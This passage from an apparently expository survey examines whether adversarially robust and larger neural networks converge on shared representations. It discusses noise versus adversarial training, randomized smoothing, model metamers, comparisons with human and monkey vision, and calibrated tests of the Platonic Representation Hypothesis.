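As a check, they trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images in which the color of one added pixel revealed the class. By ordinary stitching, this sender was highly similar to a normal CIFAR-10 network in the deep layers. Under the stricter test, similarity quickly fell to chance. It fell less for a sender trained on normal images from another initialization, as expected if the test detects which information a network uses.

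Athanasiadis and colleagues then compared two standard and two robust ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. With ordinary images, matching activations made all combinations look compatible. With inverted images, differences between robust and standard networks appeared, and pairs of robust networks matched better than any other combination. The result also held for VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, and for a ResNet-18 and a larger transformer on ImageNet100. The researchers see this as support for the view that robust networks converge.

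It supports a limited version of that view. The robust networks in each pair had the same architecture and training method, and differed only in initialization. As with STIR, some of the match may also result directly from training both networks to ignore small changes.

The inverted images may also favor robust senders. Images inverted through a robust network look more like photographs, so the stitching layer learns from images closer to those in the final test. This could help a robust sender with any receiver, but it does not explain why robust senders matched robust receivers better than standard receivers.

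Inverted images only approximately reproduce the sender's activations, and the errors can grow in later layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues compared inverted and original images within the same network and found small differences on CIFAR-10 but noticeable ones on ImageNet100. Output matching even failed to match the larger transformer with itself. No training objective was best for every architecture, and the objectives that produced higher similarity sometimes did so through cues that neither network had learned.

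Researchers have no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they can't tell which similarity score is most accurate. They can only test each method on cases where the answer seems obvious, such as a network compared with itself or networks trained on different cues. The answer is less obvious for a robust and a standard network, which may share some features and differ in others. A low score could mean either that the two networks differ greatly or that the test is too strict.

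## Robustness to random noise compared with robustness to attack

Most studies of whether robust networks learn similar features have used adversarial training rather than the less compute-intensive method of adding random noise to the training images. If any kind of robustness pushes networks toward the same features, networks trained with noise should also become more alike, but there is very little direct evidence on whether they do.

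### Comparing noise-trained networks

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, trained 339 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with noise added to a random square patch of each image, varying the patch size, noise strength and random seed. Networks that differed only in seed tended to have similar representations. But standard networks with different seeds can too, and the study does not report whether noise made representations more similar. It also included no adversarially trained networks.

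In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) compared the effect of the same kind of noise with that of changing the random seed. They trained ResNet-18s and small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with three seeds, then measured distances between the networks' representations of ordinary images, using a measure closely related to Procrustes distance. Weak noise changed a representation about as much as a new seed did, and noise stronger than about 0.2 changed it more.

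The changes followed a similar pattern for all three seeds, but the networks may not have converged, because two networks that move the same distance in the same direction stay equally far apart. The paper's measure of the distance between seeds also averages a standard pair with a noise-trained pair, so it would show only half of any convergence. Neither study used inverted images, so correlated features could have inflated the similarity in both.

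### Why noise is a weaker constraint

For a linear model, random noise favors the same solutions as an L2 attack, but much less strongly. Suppose the model predicts y with the weighted sum w·x, and training adds independent noise η with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ² to each of the n inputs. The average squared loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[(w\cdot(x+\eta)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

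Noise training is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the L2 norm of the weights. In the example with cat ears and tails, the penalty is σ² for the ears-only and tail-only classifiers and σ²/2 for the balanced one, so noise favors the balanced weights, as an L2 attack does.

Under an L2 attack, the loss is:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2=\big(|w\cdot x-y|+\epsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2$$

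For a model that fits the data exactly, the attack's penalty is ε²‖w‖². Noise with a typical length of ε has a variance of ε²/n in each of the n inputs, so its penalty is ε²‖w‖²/n, which is n times smaller. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388. A random perturbation of length 3 therefore typically moves the image by 3/388, or about 0.008, along any one direction, while an attacker can move it the full 3 in the direction that changes the model's output most. To match the attack's penalty, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3 for every pixel value. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so the noise would completely hide the image.

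In the cat example, even very weak noise eventually balances the weights, but this can take a long time. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between the two weights by 1 − 0.2σ². The difference halves in 14 steps when σ is 0.5, and in about 35,000 steps when σ is 0.01. Networks trained with weak noise could therefore keep much of the difference they started with.

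*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest successful attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers cases between random noise and unrestricted attack, where an attacker can choose any perturbation within m randomly selected dimensions of the n input dimensions. Such an attacker needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as large as an unrestricted one. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as large, so noise with a small adversarial component can be far more harmful than pure noise.

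Noise training is also inefficient because the errors it needs to correct are rare. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier that mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. Typical noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the classifier would have to mislabel only about 3 noisy copies in ten million. Long before the error rate fell that low, there would be almost no errors to learn from during training.

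Ford and colleagues found that real image networks came close to this formula. Noise training and adversarial training each improved robustness to both noise and attacks, but noise training helped more with noise and adversarial training helped more with attacks. An exception was Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, which withstood small attacks but was no better at handling noise.

### Adding noise at test time

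Noise protects much better against attacks when it is also part of the prediction. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of an image, runs them all through a network usually trained on noisy images, and averages the outputs. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe the guarantee that this gives. If p₁ is the average probability of the top label and p₂ that of the runner-up, no L2 perturbation smaller than R can change the label:

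$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

With σ at 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. An attack of that size moves the cloud of noisy copies by only 1.28 standard deviations, so the original and shifted clouds still overlap substantially. The program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

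Noise protects mainly against L2 attacks. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that, for an input with n dimensions, withstanding an L-infinity attack of size ε through smoothing is almost as hard as withstanding an L2 attack of size ε√n. An L-infinity attack of 8 brightness steps on an ImageNet input corresponds to an L2 size of about 12, four times the usual L2 ε of 3. The necessary noise would eventually drown out the image. If the features a network learns depend on the norm, noise-trained networks should be more similar to networks trained against L2 attacks than to those trained against L-infinity attacks.

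To compare what different networks respond to, Kaur and colleagues changed photographs, by an L2 distance of up to 40, until each network confidently assigned them to a chosen class. The results looked like that class for an adversarially trained network and a smoothed ResNet-50, but like noise for a standard network. Adversarial training and smoothing therefore both seem to make networks favor visible patterns over faint ones.

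This is weak evidence for shared features, because the images were compared by eye, and two networks could both produce recognizable dogs while relying on different parts of them. For the smoothed network, each step also averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies, which may explain some of the improvement. Smoothing with more noise tended to produce one coherent object, while smoothing with less noise scattered the object's parts around the image.

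*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why noise might lead networks to respond to similar patterns. A slight increase in noise adds a term to the training loss that rewards a network for staying confident in the correct label as an image becomes less typical of its class. The direction in which an image becomes less typical depends on the data, not the network, so the noise pulls every network's gradients toward the same target, though only weakly when the noise is weak.

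### What noise does to features

Training a deep network with small amounts of noise is approximately the same as adding a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to each input, much like the penalty on weights in the linear model. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that this approximation misses much of what noise does. They trained networks with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 images from noisy ones. As the noise increased, fewer units were active for each image, and many units came to detect edges or small spots. Training with the penalty instead of noise did not have these effects.

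Their explanation is that a unit blocks noise while it is off, so noise training favors units that stay off until a strong pattern clearly activates them. Noise also affects units with similar weights in the same way, so its effects on them add up, which encourages units to specialize in different patterns. That specialization would reduce the kind of interference that Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial vulnerability.

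Different networks may learn different specialized features, and Bricken and colleagues did not compare networks. They also make no claim about robustness to attack, because noise and inactive units can hide the gradients that attacks use while leaving the network vulnerable. Noise reduced activity less in classification, where the share of active units fell from 66% to 45% at a noise level of 0.3. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy after noise training, even though the last part of its training had no noise. The findings may therefore apply less well to the convolutional networks used in most studies of convergence.

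A more recent experiment suggests that noise and attacks disturb many of the same directions inside a network. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes adding noise to a network's activations along the directions in which its responses to either noisy or attacked images varied. Under attacks of size 0.04, accuracy was 69% with noise based on noisy images and 72% with noise based on attacked images. At size 0.18, the accuracies were 33% and 25%. Noise based on other natural changes to images gave less protection. Hidden gradients could account for some of the protection here too.

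### Image corruptions

Noise and attacks can also be compared by training networks against each and testing them on common corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 such corruptions.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
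|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Noise in every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Noise in half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Adding noise to half the training images gave the best average accuracy across corruptions, but that average favors noise training because several of the corruptions were themselves kinds of noise. Adding noise to every training image reduced accuracy on weather and digital corruptions. L2 adversarial training was the only method in the main comparison that improved accuracy on blur, noise, weather and digital corruptions.

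The L-infinity result in the table is for an ε of only 1 brightness step. At 8 steps, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below that of the standard network. The strongly robust networks in studies of convergence may therefore have features that help less against corruptions than those of mildly robust networks. The benefit was also very small on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where L2 training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%.

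Noise training has another weakness, which Kireev and colleagues call overfitting to the noise level. In many dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie at almost the same distance from it. A network trained only on those copies had its lowest loss near the trained noise level and did worse with more or less noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem because the attacker can choose any perturbation up to a maximum size. Adding ordinary images to the training data fixed most of the problem, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) likewise adds noise to only half of each batch.

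The accuracy of a network trained on noisy images can depend on the exact form of the noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network this way that was 57% accurate on images with the strongest noise, but only 10% accurate on the same images saved as compressed files, which look almost the same to a person.

They also found that noise training and adversarial training both made CIFAR-10 networks much worse on images with heavy fog or low contrast. At the lowest contrast, a standard network was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one 55.3%. One possible reason is that lowering the contrast makes every pattern fainter, and both kinds of training teach networks to ignore faint patterns. That would fit the filter account, because noise and attacks would be removing some of the same features.

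### One set of robust features or several

If there were a single set of robust features, training against one kind of change should help against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), using ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They used 32 attacks of five types: L-infinity, L2, L1 (which limits the total size of the changes), JPEG (which changes the values stored in a compressed JPEG file) and elastic (which slightly bends the image).

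Robustness to one type of attack sometimes carried over well to others. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against all the other types. However, training against strong elastic attacks improved accuracy against those attacks and reduced it against every other type. Kang and colleagues tested a wide range of sizes for each attack, so the choice of ε is unlikely to explain this conflict.

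*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In its example, an image has one strong feature at a known position and many faint features elsewhere. A small L-infinity attack can flip the faint features, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong one. But an attacker who can shift the image by up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, hiding it among the faint ones. A classifier that ignores those positions can withstand the shift, but it then depends on the faint features that the L-infinity attack can flip, so no classifier can do well against both attacks.

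A feature can therefore be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another, so the modified universality hypothesis needs to specify the kind of robustness. It could still hold within a family of similar changes, as Cianfarani and colleagues' results for L2 and L-infinity training suggest. But the training method can matter even within a family, since Nanda and colleagues found much lower shared invariance between networks trained with different robust losses.

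He and colleagues compared a wider range of changes, including noise, rotation, cropping and color shifts. They measured the direction in which each kind of training moved the representation away from that of a standard network. The angles between these directions ranged from about 60° to 81°, while random directions in so many dimensions would be almost exactly 90° apart. These smaller angles suggest that the different kinds of training may have related effects, but they could also arise without any shared effect. If retraining moves each network to an unrelated point, and the standard network and two retrained ones are all equally far apart, the three form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the standard network to the other two are about 60° apart.

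## Whether robust networks share more with human and animal vision

The small changes to an image that fool a standard network hardly affect people, so a network that withstands them shares one property of human vision. A stronger claim is that robust networks also rely on the features that people and animals use. Experiments in which people view images generated from networks partly support this claim, while comparisons with brain recordings support it less.

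### Inverted images as people see them

Engstrom and colleagues proposed that adversarially training a network to ignore changes that people ignore should encourage it to use features like those people use. Images made by inverting their robust networks' representations, unlike those from standard networks, resembled the target images, even when the targets came from classes absent from the training data. Matching a target's representation in a robust network required changing an image by much more than the training ε, so the effects of adversarial training extend well beyond the perturbations used in it.

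Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, while Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, asked online participants to judge it. The researchers inverted photographs through each network, starting from random pixels. In one task, participants decided whether an inverted image looked more like its target or the random pixels. In another, they matched each inverted image to one of three possible targets, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

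| Dataset and network | Training | Chose target over random pixels | Matched to correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | standard | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | standard | 0.2% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | adversarial | 38.8% | 55.4% |

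The first task partly measures how far inversion moves an image away from the random pixels, and inversion moves images farther for robust networks. The matching task is better evidence, because a large change helps participants only if it makes the image look like the right target. Participants matched 97.1% of the robust ResNet-50's images correctly even when the three targets were similar.

The robust VGG-16 is an exception. Its accuracy under attack was 48.4%, close to the ResNet-18's 50.9%, but people found its inverted images much harder to match. In the group's earlier work on shared invariance, robust VGG and ResNet networks had high STIR scores with one another. If the same is true of these networks, robust networks can share invariances that people lack.

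The results also depend on how researchers invert the images. Many methods add a term, R, that favors certain images among those whose representations match the target's. Engstrom and colleagues left R out, while other researchers have used it to favor smooth, natural-looking images. Nanda and colleagues added a third version that favors images unlike the target, as measured by LPIPS, an automatic estimate of how different two images look to people. They also used LPIPS to calculate how often the inverted images were closer to their targets than to the random pixels.

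| Dataset and network | Training | No R | R favors natural-looking images | R favors images unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | standard | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | standard | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | adversarial | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

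Favoring natural-looking images makes standard networks seem more human than they are, because some of the resemblance comes from R. Favoring images unlike the target makes almost every network score poorly, much as worst-case STIR does. But those images were optimized against LPIPS, which is based on neural networks, so they may partly exploit its weaknesses, and no participants judged them. LPIPS ranked the networks much as people did, but without R the robust ResNet-50 scored 51.0% with LPIPS and 99.5% with people.

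In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, rather than using gradient descent on the image. The generator recovered much of the color, texture and background even from a standard network's scores, but its reconstructions from a robust network's scores were closer to the originals. Because the generator did not use the classifier's gradients, this advantage cannot come only from robust networks having gradients that are easier to follow. But the method tests what information the scores contain, not which changes a network ignores. The generator had also learned what photographs usually look like and could fill in plausible details.

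### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different colors that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. As in STIR, they inverted photographs starting from random noise, but they matched the activations at one chosen stage of a network. In the networks they tested, a match at one stage carries over to every later stage, so the network gives the resulting image, called a "model metamer", the same label as the photograph.

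They kept a metamer only if the network gave it that label and the activations matched much more closely than those of randomly paired images. Participants then saw each metamer for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". If a network ignored only differences that are also irrelevant to people, participants should have recognized its metamers as easily as photographs.

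For ten standard vision networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stage, where many metamers looked like noise. The same decline occurred for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely more on shape, using images with altered textures. Neither training with labels nor a preference for texture can therefore be the main cause.

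Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognizable in all five robust vision networks tested, which covered two architectures and several kinds of attack. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, which is expected if random noise constrains a network much less than an attack does. Favoring smooth images made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but by less than adversarial training did. People still recognized late-stage metamers from robust networks less often than they recognized photographs. The task may also have exaggerated the quality of these metamers, because people can often pick the right one of 16 categories for a badly distorted image.

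The benefit extended to sound. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that identify the middle word of a two-second recording, and asked participants to pick the word they heard from a list of 793. Training networks to resist changes to the sound wave made the metamers easier for people to recognize in four of five networks. Training them to resist changes to a simulated output of the inner ear helped more.

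More robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition of final-stage metamers was 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers more recognizable.

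They also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 stages of vision networks, people tended to recognize the metamers that other networks recognized. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore seems to come from invariances specific to individual networks, and adversarial training removes some of them. This would make robust networks more similar to one another and to people.

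The correlation between people and networks is probably inflated, because early-stage metamers look almost like the original photographs and are easy for both to recognize. People could also have peculiar invariances, but researchers cannot test for these because they cannot make metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition does not inevitably produce such invariances, since fairly simple changes to a network reduced them.

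### Images that divide robust networks

Metamers test whether people recognize images that a network treats as the same. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks and people draw category boundaries in the same places. They took four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and created images that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". To keep the images somewhat natural, they adjusted the inputs of an image generator rather than individual pixels.

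For each of the 1,008 images, ten people chose between the two networks' labels. Each network's labels matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people labeled the same.

This result is weaker evidence against the networks than it sounds, because the design fixes their average at about 50%. The two networks always choose different labels, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice. One network could still have done much better than the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached about 86% to 88%, but no network came close to that with real people's choices.

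Another 17 robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the images. Average agreement was 67.3% between a network and a person, 81.3% between two people, and 67.2% between two networks. The networks therefore agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, which also counts against strong convergence among robust networks. However, images that some robust networks disagree on may be especially likely to divide others. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people.

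Adversarial training constrains a network's behavior near the training images, but Reznik and colleagues did not restrict their images to that region. The networks could therefore be robust in the usual sense and still place the boundary between lions and dogs differently than people do.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from two macaque monkeys to test whether convergence brings robust networks closer to biological vision. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories while electrodes recorded from V4 and inferior temporal (IT) cortex, two areas involved in recognizing objects.

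For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, Qian and colleagues found the direction in a representation that best separates the two, and scored each image by its position along that direction. They then correlated the scores within each category between two networks, two monkeys, or one of each. A high correlation means that the same cars are the most boat-like in both.

Noise in the recordings would lower these correlations, so they split each set of neurons or network units into two halves and calculated:

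$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}$$

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of A and halves of B, r_A is the correlation between the two halves of A, and r_B is the same for B. If r_A is 0.9 for a network, r_B is 0.4 for a monkey and r_cross is 0.18, the corrected correlation is 0.18/0.6, or 0.30.

| Comparison | Average corrected correlation |
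|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Standard network and monkey | 0.29 |
| Robust network and monkey | 0.27 |
| Two robust networks | 0.69 |

The nine robust networks had different architectures but were more similar to one another than the two monkeys were. They were no more similar to the monkeys than standard networks were, and they were also less similar to standard networks. Qian and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks converge on a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. As with shared invariance, some of the similarity among robust networks may come from the training method rather than robustness. The data came from only two animals, with 100 neurons each.

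Other evidence is more favorable to robust networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Reznik and colleagues, found that images optimized through robust networks controlled neural responses more strongly than images optimized through standard ones. The two results are compatible, because a network that shares some of the neurons' sensitivities can produce images that drive them predictably, even if it ranks ordinary cars and boats differently.

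*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) made a broader comparison and also found little overall connection. It compared the robustness of 144 ImageNet networks with their scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests of how closely networks match biological vision. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under L-infinity attack the average score on each group of benchmarks could explain, with ε in brightness steps.

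| Benchmark group | ε of 0.25 | ε of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural responses | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Human behavior | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Task performance, such as accuracy on distorted images | 19.4% | 2.3% |

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At an ε of 1, the neural benchmark that best predicted robustness measured how well a network predicts responses to textures in V2, an early visual area. Robust networks also tended to classify by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. But many behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at this ε.

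With 105 benchmarks and three attack sizes, some correlations would look strong by chance. The attacks were also weaker than the L-infinity ε of 4 commonly used in studies of robust ImageNet networks. Hoak and colleagues found that the most robust networks had similar patterns of scores across the benchmarks, while vulnerable networks varied widely. They interpret this as evidence that robustness depends on specific similarities to biological vision, but the pattern could also come from similarities in how the robust networks were trained.

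### Training networks to match the brain

Making a network more brain-like may also make it more robust. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match recordings from monkey IT cortex. According to Qian and colleagues, the networks became more robust to attack and behaved more like people. This suggests that some features of biological vision are robust, but it does not mean that robust training would find them. There may be many ways to withstand small perturbations, only some of which resemble the brain's.

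An earlier approach, the VOne network, builds biology into the architecture by starting with a fixed block of filters modeled on the primary visual cortex. Its designers reported that the block improved robustness. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven VOne networks because their attacks could not run properly on them. They suspect that the block hides the gradients that attacks need, so earlier tests may have overestimated its benefit.

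This matters for Feather and colleagues' comparison of a VOne version of AlexNet with a version that blurs its activations before reducing their resolution. The two seemed equally robust, but the blurring network had much more recognizable metamers. If the VOne network was actually less robust, the comparison is weaker evidence that robustness and recognizable metamers are separate.

### Dimensions that many networks share

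Recent work on shared features gives more reason to expect convergence in general. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each network, they calculated the similarity between its representations of every pair of photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to photographs of food, and another to photographs of red things.

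They paired each dimension with its counterpart in every other network and averaged the squared cosines between the two lists of weights. After a correction for chance, a score of 1 would mean that every network has that dimension. The highest score was 0.54. Most networks had both widely shared and nearly unique dimensions.

More widely shared dimensions matched biological vision better. Networks' average scores correlated with how well they predicted activity in monkey IT cortex (0.74) and which of three objects people would call the odd one out (0.76). Within networks, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted the odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. When researchers trained nine networks further to match human similarity judgments, eight came to share more dimensions with other networks.

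Chen and Bonner had earlier found a similar pattern with human brain scans. According to van Bree's *When neural network representations converge* (2024), they found that the dimensions networks share tend to be those that brain activity can predict. This was partly true even of untrained networks, so some of the match comes from how the networks process images before they learn anything.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Qian and colleagues, whose robust networks became more alike without becoming more like monkey vision. One difference between the studies is the range of networks they compared. A dimension shared by 162 networks with different architectures, training data and objectives probably reflects something about the visual world, whereas a feature shared by nine networks with similar adversarial training could be a side effect of that training. Mahner and colleagues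 do not report separate results for robust networks, so it is unclear whether robust training adds to the widely shared dimensions or creates new ones that only robust networks have.

The two studies also measured different things. Mahner and colleagues' most widely shared dimensions mainly distinguish kinds of objects, and about 78% of their variation is between categories. Qian and colleagues compared images only within a category, where such dimensions matter less. Networks and brains could both separate cars from boats but differ in which cars they represent as most similar to boats. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the links Mahner and colleagues found with brain activity and human judgments persisted after they controlled for how strongly each network's dimensions grouped images by category.

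## Convergence through scale, and the evidence from language models

Scale is another proposed reason, besides robustness, for networks to become alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge as they get larger and learn from more data and tasks. They expect this even of networks trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and text, because all the data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows.

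### Why size and breadth might make networks alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- Task generality: each additional task rules out some representations, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer to choose from.
- Capacity: if there is one best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it, whatever their architecture.
- Simplicity bias: deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, which would keep them from using their extra capacity in different, needlessly complicated ways.

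The argument from task generality resembles Jones's argument about robustness because in both, a constraint narrows the possible solutions. A network that only has to tell cats from toucans can rely on either the ears or the tail. If it also has to recognize Manx cats, which have no tail, and Scottish Folds, whose ears are folded down, it needs to detect both. But none of the three arguments requires the shared features to be robust. If a faint pattern in photographs helps with many tasks, large networks could all learn it and be vulnerable to the same small changes.

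Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized case in which convergence is exact. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With f(a) as its representation of observation a, the best solution satisfies:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

P(a, b) is the share of nearby pairs that consist of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are the shares of all observations that are a and b, and c is a constant. Suppose dogs and leashes each make up 1% of observations, and a dog with a leash makes up 0.05% of nearby pairs. That is five times the 0.01% expected by chance, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, this ratio is the same for pictures and sentences, so an image network and a text network learn the same similarities.

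Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can't converge on information that only some of them receive.

### The main measurements

Huh and colleagues measured similarity as the fraction of nearest neighbors that two networks share, so sharing five of ten gives a score of 0.5. They compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, objectives and training data. Networks that did well on a range of other visual tasks had similar representations, while those that did badly varied more.

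They then compared vision networks with language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and usually learn by predicting the next one. They used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures closest to the picture in the vision network and the ten captions closest to the caption in the language model, and counted how many of these pictures and captions belonged together. The overlap was greater for better language models and for more detailed captions.

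The score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the networks clearly share something, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. The trend also can't show which of the three causes is responsible, because better models tend to be larger and to have learned from more data.

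### How network size inflates similarity scores

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks get higher similarity scores without being more alike, one related to width and one to depth.

For CKA, the problem with width is the bias that Murphy and colleagues demonstrated with random numbers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average score when the inputs of one network are randomly shuffled:

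$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

Here n is the number of inputs, and r_A and r_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers. A layer's effective dimension counts the directions in which its activations vary, giving less weight to directions with little variation. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both layers, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.10. If one layer's effective dimension rises to 400, it is about 0.20. Effective dimension affects nearest-neighbor overlap much less, because the overlap expected by chance depends only on the number of neighbors and inputs.

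Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and reported the highest score. Deeper networks can score higher on this measure by chance, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

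To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate the score against shuffled data:

1. Calculate the score that the study will report, such as the maximum over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their main simulations) and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
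4. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 gives a calibrated score of 0.29. If a larger network has a raw score of 0.6 but a threshold of 0.5, its calibrated score is only 0.20, so similarity falls with size after calibration even though the raw score rises.

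Gröger and colleagues recalculated the similarity of 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation, raw score | Correlation, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

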